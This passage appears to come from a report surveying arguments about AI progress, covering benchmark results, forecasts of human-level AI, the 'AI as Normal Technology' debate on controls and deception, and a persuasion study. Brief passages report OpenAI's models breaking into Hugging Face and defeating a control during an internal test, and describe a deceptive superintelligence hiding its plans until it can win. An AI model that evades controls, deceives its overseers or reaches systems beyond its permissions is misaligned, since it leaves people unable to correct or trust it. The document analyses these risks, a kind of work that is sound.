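*The Gorilla Is Not an Argument* objects to people who cite leaderboard scores without saying what the test is supposed to measure. A system can do well at a task because it has practised that task or a very similar one. The AI researcher François Chollet therefore defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency", or roughly how quickly a system learns something new given what it already knows.

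Chollet's ARC-AGI tests apply this idea. ARC-AGI-3, the latest, puts the player in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, and people can solve all of them. When it came out in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.5%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test. In July, Claude Opus 5 scored about 30%. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation reports that Astra scored 62.7% in September.

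The same model scored 99.9% on the same day with a different "harness", the software that passes the task to the model and manages its memory. That harness used memory features that OpenAI had designed. The 62.7% score came from the foundation's standard harness, which works the same way for every company's models, so it is the one to compare with the earlier scores. The higher score is still informative, because anyone using the model for a difficult job, including a harmful one, would choose the best software available.

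FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems. QbitAI, a Chinese technology publication, reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that the best score was about 5% when the test launched in July 2025, and that Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. These scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026, Epoch AI replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43, in an update that fixed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems.

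The test's many errors can't account for the rise in scores, though they give sceptics a reason to doubt it. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems were faulty, and the best model of 2025 had solved all of them without getting credit, its true score would still have been under 50%. Astra later solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the test saturated, meaning that it can no longer distinguish between the best systems.

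### The Riemann hypothesis

Mathematicians had no known proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had found one. He published it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem* reports that the proof is over 250,000 pages long, so nobody is going to read all of it.

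The computer can confirm only that each step follows from the one before. Experts also have to check that the code states the right problem and that the proof has no hidden assumptions, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. Eisenstadt and Metz report in *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis* that Andrew Sutherland of MIT verified the work on his own computer and has seen at least three other verifications. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, told The New York Times that he was "98 or 99 percent certain" the proof was right.

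The claim is therefore much better supported than it was on the day of the announcement, though it isn't officially settled. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, requires publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years.

This counts against the view that AI only does well on tests. But it was joint work. Alpöge says that he steered the research towards a promising approach, and that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Mathematics also suits machines unusually well, because they can check their own work and don't need a laboratory. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis is little evidence about whether Claude could run a company or carry out a coup.

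### Language models as the wrong route

LeCun calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). He has argued for years that a system trained to predict text learns how people describe the world but not how it works. Small children learn that objects fall by watching and handling them, long before they can read. LeCun wants machines to learn "world models" in a similar way, from video and the results of their own actions.

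The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is more concerned with reliability. A language model can solve a hard problem and then fail at an easy one, and the user has no good way of knowing which to expect. He wrote in 2022 that deep learning was "hitting a wall", and in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* (March 2026) he still thought that forecasts of imminent AGI had been "widely off the mark".

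Marcus was right that AGI would not arrive by then, but there is much less evidence for his claim that deep learning was hitting a wall. Alexander's trophy example came from Marcus, and models after GPT-3 handled it correctly.

LeCun and Marcus can reasonably reply that the leading systems of 2026 differ from GPT-3 in more than size. Developers train them by trial and error on tasks with checkable answers, and connect them to other programs such as Lean, which applies strict logical rules in a way that a language model doesn't. Marcus has long argued for combining neural networks with such tools, so he could claim some of the recent successes as support for his view.

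If that is right, though, LeCun's argument gives much less reason to expect a long delay. The limits of language models would hold back human-level AI for long only if companies used nothing else, and they have a strong incentive to add whatever is missing. He may be right that human-level AI needs a different design, but the company that builds it may well get there by modifying the systems it already has.

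Marcus also gives one of the better reasons to think catastrophe doesn't require superintelligence. He fears that governments will use AI in war while it is still unreliable, and that this could accidentally accelerate a war and cause "thousands or millions of unnecessary deaths". Less reliable AI would make this more dangerous.

### Not knowing how to build it

In July 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said we are now "in the singularity", the point at which machines surpass people and improve themselves too fast for anyone to follow. Riemer and Peter (2026) reply in *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI* that nobody has built such a machine. A model's weights stay fixed after training, so the model that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from doing it. They add that a model holds no goals of its own, and that people have to store the goal outside the model and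 feed it back in at every step.

The description of ordinary models was right in July, although the experiment in which a model edited its own weights has since produced a small exception. Improvement can still continue, because a company can use a fixed model to help train its successor, which is how most AI research by AI now works. A system that receives its goal from outside can still pursue it in ways nobody intended. Riemer and Peter accept this and think we need guardrails for it.

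More generally, the fact that nobody knows how to build something doesn't show that it is far off. Developers discover what a model can do after training it, rather than designing each ability, and they are often surprised. Anthropic said in August that it was working on the Riemann hypothesis with Claude but did not expect Claude's methods to lead to a proof, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge announced a proof about three months later. If the company that makes the model can't foresee a result three months away, neither sceptics nor believers can be confident about whether a similar surprise will happen in the next twenty years.

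### Brooks's dated predictions

Few sceptics have risked being proved wrong as much as Brooks, the roboticist who answered Musk in 2014. On 1 January 2018, he published a list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and human space travel. Many of the dates are given as "no earlier than". *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (Brooks, 2025) is his seventh annual review of how the predictions had held up.

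| Prediction from 2018 | Date | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The popular press starts running stories that the era of deep learning is over | By 2020 | Whatever the press wrote, the era was not over |
| Experts agree on a "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | Brooks counts language models as a hit, but they are a form of deep learning |
| A conversational program keeps track of long-term context without falling into obvious patterns | Laboratory version no earlier than 2023, public use in 2025 | About right |
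| Dexterous robot hands are generally available | 2030 to 2040 | Open |
| A robot seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | No earlier than 2048 | Open |
| A robot understands its own existence, or that of people, as a six-year-old does | Not in his lifetime | Open |

Brooks's prediction about conversation is impressive, since few people in 2018 would have guessed the date so closely. His prediction about the next big thing is more doubtful. He thought deep learning was nearing its limits and expected something important to replace it between 2023 and 2027. Something important did arrive in that period, but it was a much larger version of deep learning.

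"No earlier than" is a cautious prediction, because the forecaster can be wrong only if something happens before the given date. It also means that most of the list's boldest claims are still open. These are about robots, such as one as faithful as a dog, and they may well turn out right without showing much about software. An AI wouldn't need that quality to break into computer networks or help design a virus.

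Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, has a section on what surprised him and what he missed eight years earlier. Later that year, he decided to retire his prediction tables, explaining in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that the remaining dates were getting sparse and that many things had gone differently from how everyone expected.

Brooks will continue his reviews with five newer predictions for the period up to January 2036, covering quantum computers, self-driving cars, humanoid robots, neural computation and language models. He calls them "directional", but some are quite specific. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026*, Brooks (2026) expects Waymo and Zoox to determine whether self-driving cars succeed in the United States. He also expects language models to need a great deal of machinery around them to keep them boxed in. That prediction already looks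 good, although he probably didn't mean it as a warning about models escaping.

Brooks notes in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade* that none of the five predictions extends beyond the decade. They therefore can't show whether superintelligence is decades or centuries away.

### What forecasters expect

Professional forecasters have also underestimated AI progress. In a 2022 tournament that Williams describes, "superforecasters", people with a record of successful prediction, gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, did better with a 2021 scenario describing the next five years of AI, which Williams thinks has held up surprisingly well.

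One good scenario doesn't make everyone who expects superhuman AI soon a good forecaster. People remember Kokotajlo's scenario partly because it did well, and Musk missed his predicted dates despite having direct access to the laboratories. Still, the Olympiad forecasts were wrong by a wide margin, and many policymakers consider the people who made them the best available forecasters.

Current forecasts of human-level AI differ by more than twenty years:

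| Forecaster | What would have to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, April 2025 | AI reaches the level described in *AI 2027* | 2027 as the single likeliest year, with later medians |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | The "first general AI system" | October 2032 |
| Alexander, June 2026 | AI can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 (even odds) |
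| AI Impacts survey of researchers | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute superforecasters, 2026 | AI beats all but the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, 2026 | The same | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

Metaculus, a website where anyone can register forecasts, has two questions with very different standards. Under the easier one, a system counts as "weakly general" if it passes a handful of tests, most of them on a screen. The harder one also requires it to assemble a complicated model car from instructions.

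The institute's median date of 2050 applies only if most of its panel comes to agree before 2100 that AGI exists. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) puts the median estimate of that chance at 80%, which implies a chance of roughly 40% by 2050. The panel is therefore more sceptical than the date alone suggests. However, the institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

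Different definitions explain only part of the disagreement. AI Impacts has traditionally asked about every task, including physical ones, which should produce a later date than a question about mainly non-physical jobs, yet its date is eight years earlier. Respondents evidently also disagree about how fast AI is advancing.

None of these dates is a forecast of superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. How much longer that would take depends on how quickly AI could improve itself, which is disputed.

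### Doubts about direction and doubts about speed

Williams offers a more useful way to sort the dispute than by date. He identifies a "superintelligence perspective" consisting of three predictions: AI will soon automate AI research, this will quickly produce machines far better than people at nearly everything, and those machines will then transform the world very fast. Each prediction combines a view about where AI is heading with a view about speed and scale.

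Dan Williams is sympathetic to scepticism about AI self-improvement, superintelligence and rapid transformation. Crazy things rarely happen, so a prediction of the fastest change in human history needs very good evidence. But he argues that the good sceptical arguments show, at most, that self-improvement will be slower, superintelligence more uneven and less powerful, and the transformation more gradual than believers expect. They don't show that AI is heading in a different direction. Williams expects a revolution at least as large as the Industrial Revolution in a much shorter time, as he says in Mounk's *Dan Williams on Why AI (Probably) Won’t Kill Us*.

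The results of 2026 have weakened the claim about benchmarks most. Sceptics can no longer attribute the scores to practice alone, at least in mathematics and programming, although tests still contain errors and scores still depend on the software around a model. The claim that language models are the wrong route has also become much less useful as a forecast, because progress continued when sceptics expected it to stop. LeCun could still be right that these systems will never reach human level in the physical world, where there is much less evidence.

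The other two claims still stand because they were never really predictions. No test score can show that intelligence is a single quantity, so Pinker can accept every result from 2026 without contradicting himself. No one has produced a design for a superintelligence or a good estimate of how far away one is. These are good reasons to distrust precise dates, including distant ones, but not to think that Ng's comparison with overpopulation on Mars is still right.

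If the doubts about speed are right, people will have more time to prepare, provided they use it. Doubts about scale matter more to the superintelligence-centred picture, because an uneven machine with serious weaknesses would be much less likely to gain a decisive strategic advantage. But such a machine could still be excellent at finding security holes or helping somebody design a pathogen, so scepticism about superintelligence is no reason to worry less about those dangers.

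## "AI as Normal Technology" and its two testable predictions

*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is the fullest alternative to the superintelligence-centred view. The Knight First Amendment Institute published it in April 2025. In it, they call superintelligence, as people usually imagine it, an incoherent idea. But they accept that AI will probably keep becoming more capable indefinitely, whereas the sceptics whose forecasts have aged worst expected it to stop improving. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people can stay in control of AI even if it keeps improving.

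Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to include technologies as important as electricity and the internet. They call AI normal because they see it as a tool, expect its largest effects to take decades to arrive, and think people can control it without scientific breakthroughs or drastic laws. The essay happened to appear two weeks after *AI 2027*, and readers have treated the two as opposites ever since.

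### Capability, power and control

Narayanan and Kapoor, like Pinker, doubt that anyone can measure intelligence on a single scale. They also think people should worry about power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, rather than intelligence. People today can alter the planet's climate with much the same brains as their prehistoric ancestors, because they have better tools and more knowledge. Narayanan and Kapoor regard AI as another such tool, and see no useful sense in which it is more intelligent than people using it.

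This last claim is nearly true by definition. If every advance in AI also counts as an advance for the people using it, AI can never overtake them. The comparison is informative only where the people contribute something, and Narayanan and Kapoor concede that in chess a person working with a machine can hardly do better than play the machine's moves.

Their account of how people might lose control doesn't depend on that definition, or on whether AI is humanlike or superhuman. AI becomes more capable, its capability brings it power, and with enough power it escapes control. People could try to prevent either the gain in power or the loss of control. Those who fear superintelligence mostly assume that a sufficiently capable machine will acquire power whatever anyone does, so they rely on alignment to keep it from using that power against people. Narayanan and Kapoor instead want to keep it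 from acquiring that power.

They borrow most of their methods from other kinds of engineering:

- Auditors examine a system before its release and at intervals afterwards.
- Monitoring software alerts a person when the system behaves unexpectedly.
- Under the principle of "least privilege", the system has access only to what its task requires.
- Fail-safes and circuit breakers stop it, or return it to a safe state, when something goes wrong.
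- Designers make its actions reversible wherever they can.

"AI as Normal Technology" argues against having a person approve every action. That would cancel most of the benefit of automation, and the person would soon be approving everything without looking.

HAL, Musk's "puppy dog", illustrates the point well, since without control of the ship it would have been no more than a nuisance.

Narayanan and Kapoor use similar reasoning against the paperclip machine. A robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, but its owners would then switch it off and redesign it. Organisations try new technology on minor jobs first, so nobody would put a machine that takes orders too literally in charge of anything important.

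This answer works for a machine that can't pretend, but Bostrom's machine behaves well in every minor job because it is waiting until it can win. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception a "mere engineering problem" and point out that developers can examine a model's internal workings and use other AI to help catch it lying. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, which also published *AI 2027*, accepts that such controls are valuable while AI is close to human ability. It compares their use on much more capable AI to ordinary computer security, which stops common criminals but is useless against Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service. Spy agencies facing such an opponent also make sure their own agents are loyal, and in the reply's analogy, alignment would do this for AI.

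The Mossad analogy shows where the argument needs superintelligence. If AI never gets far ahead of people with good tools, imperfect controls may be enough, since people can notice and repair failures. If it does, it may control what auditors see. But a much weaker system can also defeat a badly built control, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026. That happened during an internal test, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect the risks to come mainly from deployment.

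### Fast progress, slow effects

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to be slow even if AI methods improve very quickly. They divide progress into stages, starting with invention, which produces new methods such as language models, and innovation, which turns those methods into products. People and firms then have to adopt the products, and organisations, laws and habits have to change before anyone gets the full benefit. Different things limit the speed of each stage, and a breakthrough in methods does little to speed up the later ones.

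The main precedent in "AI as Normal Technology" is electricity. For nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electrification barely showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from it until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

The need for safety also slows the development and adoption of AI. The program AlphaZero played chess against itself and within hours was better than any human. Self-driving cars have taken more than two decades to develop because their makers couldn't let them learn by crashing. Hospitals have similar reasons for caution. A sepsis prediction tool from the medical software company Epic seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in real hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics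 for sepsis.

The AI Futures Project objects that hospitals are among the most cautious adopters, while the boldest adopters determine how fast AI spreads. Doctors also didn't wait for their hospitals to decide. The project cites a study in which 76% of them used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors in 2024 reported asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. The two figures evidently measure different things, which is typical of this dispute.

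Counting users also reveals little about how much they use AI. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. In an O'Reilly article, Narayanan makes the same point about "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer. On a given day, less than 1% of people with free ChatGPT accounts and less than 7% of paying customers used these models.

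Figures for firms also suggest gradual change. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok published figures in August 2026 from a US Census Bureau survey, in which the share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months on the same question. If the share keeps rising by the same number of points, half of American firms will be using AI in a little under five years, or in less than three if it keeps growing by the same proportion. Either pace is much faster than electrification, although a firm can count as a user long before it has reorganised its work. The journalist Derek Thompson, an admirer of the essay, adds that radiologists' employment and wages are still rising, years after people began predicting that AI would replace them.

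The evidence for slow economic effects is fairly good, but it is much weaker evidence about catastrophe, because the economy depends mostly on the average firm, while a single reckless user could cause a disaster. The adopters that matter most to the AI Futures Project are AI laboratories, governments and armed forces. At least one laboratory, Anthropic, has adopted AI very quickly, and Claude writes most of its code. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis because much of it is classified and it has dynamics of its own. That is reasonable, but it means their reassurance doesn't cover one of the areas where an accident could kill the most people.

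Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge some of this in a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025). They expect slow effects even if capabilities advance rapidly, so neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their thesis. Their arguments about the economy and about safety are largely separate, and a reader can accept either set without the other. They don't expect recursive self-improvement to produce superintelligence, because a better technical design can't remove obstacles in the outside world. But they admit in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happens. METR's finding that AI has already sped up Anthropic's progress should therefore concern them more than another benchmark record.

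### What Narayanan and Kapoor predicted

A worldview that no breakthrough could change may be impossible to test. Narayanan and Kapoor reduce that risk by making two specific predictions. They think many real-world tasks have a high "irreducible error", meaning uncertainty that nobody can eliminate, and that trained people already perform close to the limit. They therefore expect that AI, which far surpassed people at chess, will not do so at these tasks.

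They predict that AI won't "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at two such tasks:

1. forecasting geopolitical events, such as elections;
2. persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

The humans in the comparison may work in teams and use simple automated tools.

Both abilities matter for catastrophe because they correspond roughly to strategy and social manipulation, two of Bostrom's six superpowers. Audits and shutdowns also depend on people, and a sufficiently persuasive machine might talk them out of doing their jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that AI will be much easier to control if the worry about superhuman persuasion proves unfounded.

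The AI Futures Project sees no reason why the limit on forecasting ability should be at the human level. In 1980, people would have thought professional pundits were the best possible forecasters. By 2010 they would have chosen individual superforecasters, and by 2020 teams of superforecasters, and they would have been wrong each time. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in "AI as Normal Technology" that they never meant that the limit was permanent. They say it shifts as data and training improve, and that advances in AI can help human forecasters too.

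That clarification is reasonable, but it makes the predictions harder to test. If people may use the best available AI, they can lose to it only by making its answers worse. The original wording allowed them only simple automated tools, which is a stricter and fairer condition.

### Debaters and canvassers against AI

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026, in which AI competed with human persuaders, including experts. The study analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In most of them, a participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader without being told which, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

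The human persuaders ranged from ordinary people to 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in agreement, compared with control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
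| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The coaching didn't significantly improve the debaters' results, even though it let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at any point in their own conversations. The AI lost its advantage only when Hackenburg and colleagues made it write as briefly and slowly as the debaters did, at which point it and the coached debaters were equally persuasive. Normally the AI sent 294 words almost instantly, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54.

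The AI seems to have been more persuasive because it said more. Slowing it down cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. For both human and AI persuaders, the number of claims was closely related to how far people changed their minds. The number of accurate claims predicted this less well, and participants were almost entirely unable to tell when a persuader was making things up.

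In a separate experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and, after a conversation, could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers, paid £140 an hour, from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, people who talked to a canvasser gave about 7p more on average, and those who talked to the AI gave about 21p more.

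None of this refutes the prediction as Narayanan and Kapoor worded it. Changing one's view of a government policy isn't acting against one's own interest. Giving to charity costs money, but people often do it voluntarily. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay made that objection in 2025 to an earlier test in which people gave up a £20 bonus. That was more than a year before these results, so Narayanan and Kapoor didn't devise the objection to dismiss them. By the same reasoning, the £1 in the 2026 experiment doesn't count either. The experiment also gave people little chance to use tools during a conversation, because it prevented them from pasting in prepared text.

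The results do weaken the reasoning behind the prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that human slowness doesn't matter for most tasks, but here it accounted for all of the AI's advantage. The debaters were evidently not close to the limit of what anyone can achieve in a fourteen-minute text conversation. A team allowed to paste facts from a prepared library might match the AI, but nobody has shown this.

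The effects also mostly faded. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the canvassers nor the AI had a detectable effect on a new decision about giving to the charity. These results give little support to Musk's prediction that persuasive machines will "one-shot" people, although the experiment didn't test the effect of talking to the same AI every day.

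A proper test of the prediction would have an AI compete with skilled con artists at getting people to do something that seriously harms their own interests. Researchers probably could not run such a test ethically. AI that is not superintelligent is already superhuman at a milder form of persuasion, and Hackenburg and colleagues warn that this could give power to the companies that decide which positions their models will argue for.

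### The Metaculus Cup

Forecasting is easier to test, because forecasts can be checked against what happens. Until recently, professional forecasters were clearly ahead of AI. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that bots scored worse than professionals in all four quarterly comparisons from the third quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2025. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) reported that people were still ahead, but projected that AI might overtake its ordinary users by April and its professionals by the middle of 2027.

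On 5 September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Hundreds of entrants forecast, for example, whether an American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres, and what Brent crude oil would cost. One man in Texas built the winning bot, spending under 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

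Speed helps in forecasting, as it does in persuasion. A forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen writes in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that a language model can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. Preseen's agent read election results in Amharic for a question about Ethiopia, and followed Vatican newsletters for one about the Pope's travels. Developers can also give a bot only the information that was available before a past event, see how well it would have predicted the outcome, and repeat the exercise as often as they like. Human forecasters can't practice this way because they can't forget what happened. These advantages count against Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that large amounts of computation give no decisive advantage in forecasting, as they do in chess.

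But the cup doesn't refute their prediction either. Many of the questions weren't geopolitical, and the human entrants weren't necessarily the best in the world and didn't compete as teams. The questions also covered only about four months. Even the forecaster who works with Preseen compares tournament results like these to exhibition matches.

ForecastBench, a continuing test that compares AI with superforecasters, is more rigorous in some ways. According to Epoch AI, it takes some questions from prediction markets and generates others from databases on subjects such as armed conflict and share prices. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best models had probably caught up. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, so the models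 were catching up with a benchmark that stayed fixed. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a stake in the matter, as Preseen does on the other side, but the objection is sound. Parity would in any case be consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform people.

Some evidence supports their idea of a limit. On market questions, ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, calculated that by 11 August none of the 527 forecasters tested, human or machine, had reliably beaten that price. The superforecasters and one AI system came closest. The price may already reflect nearly everything anyone could know about these events.

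Some AI traders seem to beat the market. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. But that was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, and people hear about such traders because they won. The AI company FutureSearch made a more ordinary 6% on $100,000 over the summer.

AI is also less impressive at conditional forecasts, which estimate how one event would affect the chance of another. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander says AI now equals or beats the best people on traditional questions, but reports that experts still consider it worse than top superforecasters on conditional ones. Conditional forecasts matter more for catastrophe because a machine that planned to seize power would need to predict the effects of its own actions, and it could be excellent at predicting oil prices without being able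 to do that.

The forecasting prediction now looks more likely to fail than the one about persuasion, since developers are improving their systems quickly and anyone can check the results. Whether it fails "meaningfully" will depend on the margin. So far, no AI system outperforms human forecasters by anything like the margin seen in chess. A machine that forecast world events slightly better than the best human teams would be useful to a government or a hedge fund, but it would not give them anything close to a decisive strategic advantage.

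### Resilience and speculative risks

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to concentrate on resilience, preparing society to limit the damage when something goes wrong. Much of this would help however AI develops. They recommend early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, mandatory reporting of accidents, more technical expertise in government and support for a free press. They also want to make powerful AI widely available to defenders so that, for example, software companies can find security holes before criminals do.

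Narayanan and Kapoor oppose "nonproliferation", or restricting advanced AI to a few organisations. They argue that the necessary knowledge is already widespread and the cost of training a given level of AI keeps falling, so enforcement would have to become increasingly intrusive. If most products depended on a handful of models, a flaw in one model could affect every product built on it at once, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Restrictions would also concentrate power, which worries them more than a rogue machine does.

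"AI as Normal Technology" acknowledges a conflict between policies. Open models and competition make society more resilient if AI is a normal technology, but could make a superintelligence harder to contain. Restrictions do the reverse. The paper recommends cautiously widening access and being ready to change course. This assumes there will be time to do so, but a government can't recall a model once people everywhere have copied it.

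"AI as Normal Technology" gives the risk of catastrophic misalignment less weight because it considers that risk "speculative", meaning that the true risk may be zero and that more research could settle the question. Its example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 until they measured its path better. The paper contrasts this with nuclear war, where further observation would do little to settle the probability.

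In its reply, the AI Futures Project doubts this distinction. It points out that forecasters also disagree widely about nuclear war. On Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 runs from 16% to 40%. It adds that in early March 2020, some commentators considered a global coronavirus pandemic too speculative to worry about because it depended on unproven assumptions.

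The asteroid is an odd example for playing down a risk, since astronomers were right to take a 2% chance seriously until they could rule it out. Narayanan and Kapoor do want more research on AI risks, and they call reducing uncertainty a "first-rate" policy goal. They disagree with the AI Futures Project about what to do in the meantime. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restricting people's freedom based on probabilities that lack a solid foundation, while the AI Futures Project thinks it is wrong to assume AI is safe just because the risks are unknown.

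Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI could contribute to disasters without superintelligence. Their example is an AI agent that controls almost every consumer device and destroys data on a catastrophic scale, though they mainly blame the concentration of power behind it. They also accept that the risk of bioweapons is real, but say it is no more an AI risk than an internet risk, because information about such weapons is already online and the same defences work in either case. The comparison with the internet is right only if AI gives a would-be attacker little more than a search engine does.

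## Catastrophe by people using narrower AI: pandemics and nuclear weapons

Narayanan and Kapoor regard an engineered plague as a danger that both AI and the internet pose. Sotos, the physician who calls concern about superintelligence secondary, thinks that such a plague could end civilisation soon and that software far short of superintelligence is bringing it closer.

### A mind and its connections

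Sotos separates a "central system", which has some degree of intelligence, from the "peripheral systems" through which it acts on the world. He locates the danger in the peripheral systems. Joseph Stalin's brain was not a superintelligence, but with the Soviet security apparatus at his disposal, Stalin could kill a million people in two peacetime years, which Sotos says he could not have done in Switzerland.

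Sotos expects people with "savant" software, his term for narrow AI, to pose nearly every threat that a superintelligence could, and to do so earlier, because people already control the deadliest peripheral systems. Bostrom describes a superintelligence that designs a plague and tricks human accomplices into making it. Sotos finds this story perfectly consistent but thinks worrying about it today is misguided, because malicious people can supply the motive and the laboratory and would need software only for the biology.

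He adds that very capable biological software must come before superintelligence, because a superintelligence has to excel at biology along with everything else. This doesn't quite follow, since one machine could acquire all those skills at about the same time. The software that worries biosecurity experts in 2026 is broader than what he calls narrow, but it is still far from superintelligent, so his main point holds.

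A bigger difficulty is that Sotos counts words as a peripheral system, so any AI that talks to people is indirectly connected to everything those people control. A more capable AI can also gain connections nobody meant to give it, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face. If intelligence helps an AI reach weapons, the danger can't lie in the weapons alone.

Sotos argues that a new superintelligence would still need physical supplies that take time to make, and that people could use that time to stop it. He also points out that snakes kill a hundred thousand people every year despite their tiny brains, so intellect isn't all that matters. But people would have to notice what the machine was doing, and the treacherous machine Bostrom describes would hide its plans until it had everything it needed.

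### How long a civilisation lasts

To measure how much danger a superintelligence would add, Sotos supposes that N people could each end civilisation, that they act independently, and that each has the same probability P of doing it in any given year. The chance that none of them does it for y years is (1 − P)^(N·y). Setting this equal to one half and solving for y gives the median lifetime of the civilisation:

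median lifetime = ln 0.5 / (N · ln(1 − P))

In his example, 3,000 molecular biologists know how to do it, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of doing it each year. The median time until one of them does is 231 years. A superintelligence exactly as dangerous as one biologist would raise the total to 3,001 and shorten the median by 28 days. If there were already 30,000 biologists, adding the superintelligence would shorten it by less than seven hours.

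People who fear superintelligence think it would be much more dangerous than a biologist, so Sotos also tries larger values. He equates a machine a hundred times as dangerous with a hundred more biologists and calls this "hardly a newsworthy event", although by his own formula it would shorten the median by seven and a half years. His most hostile machine has a 5% chance of ending civilisation each year. He says this is equivalent to giving 50,000 more people the ability to end civilisation, but doesn't calculate the new median, which would be about 13 years with 3,000 biologists.

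| People able to end civilisation, at P = one in a million | Median lifetime | Loss from one more such person | Median after adding a superintelligence with P = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 231 years | 28 days | 12.8 years |
| 30,000 | 23 years | Under 7 hours | 8.5 years |
| 180,000 | 3.9 years | 11 minutes | 3.0 years |

The 180,000 in the last row is the number of people who published at least five papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015, which Sotos uses as a rough measure of sophisticated knowledge.

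A hostile superintelligence can therefore shorten the civilisation's median lifespan by 28 days or 218 years, depending on the value chosen for its P. Sotos took his 5% from the 2008 poll, where it was the chance of a billion deaths over 92 years, but he used it as a yearly figure, which overstates the poll's estimate. Spread evenly over the 92 years, it would still shorten the median from 231 years to about 195. The P for each biologist matters just as much. If it were one in ten million, the median would be about 2,310 years without the hostile superintelligence and 13 with it, and the machine would account for almost all the danger.

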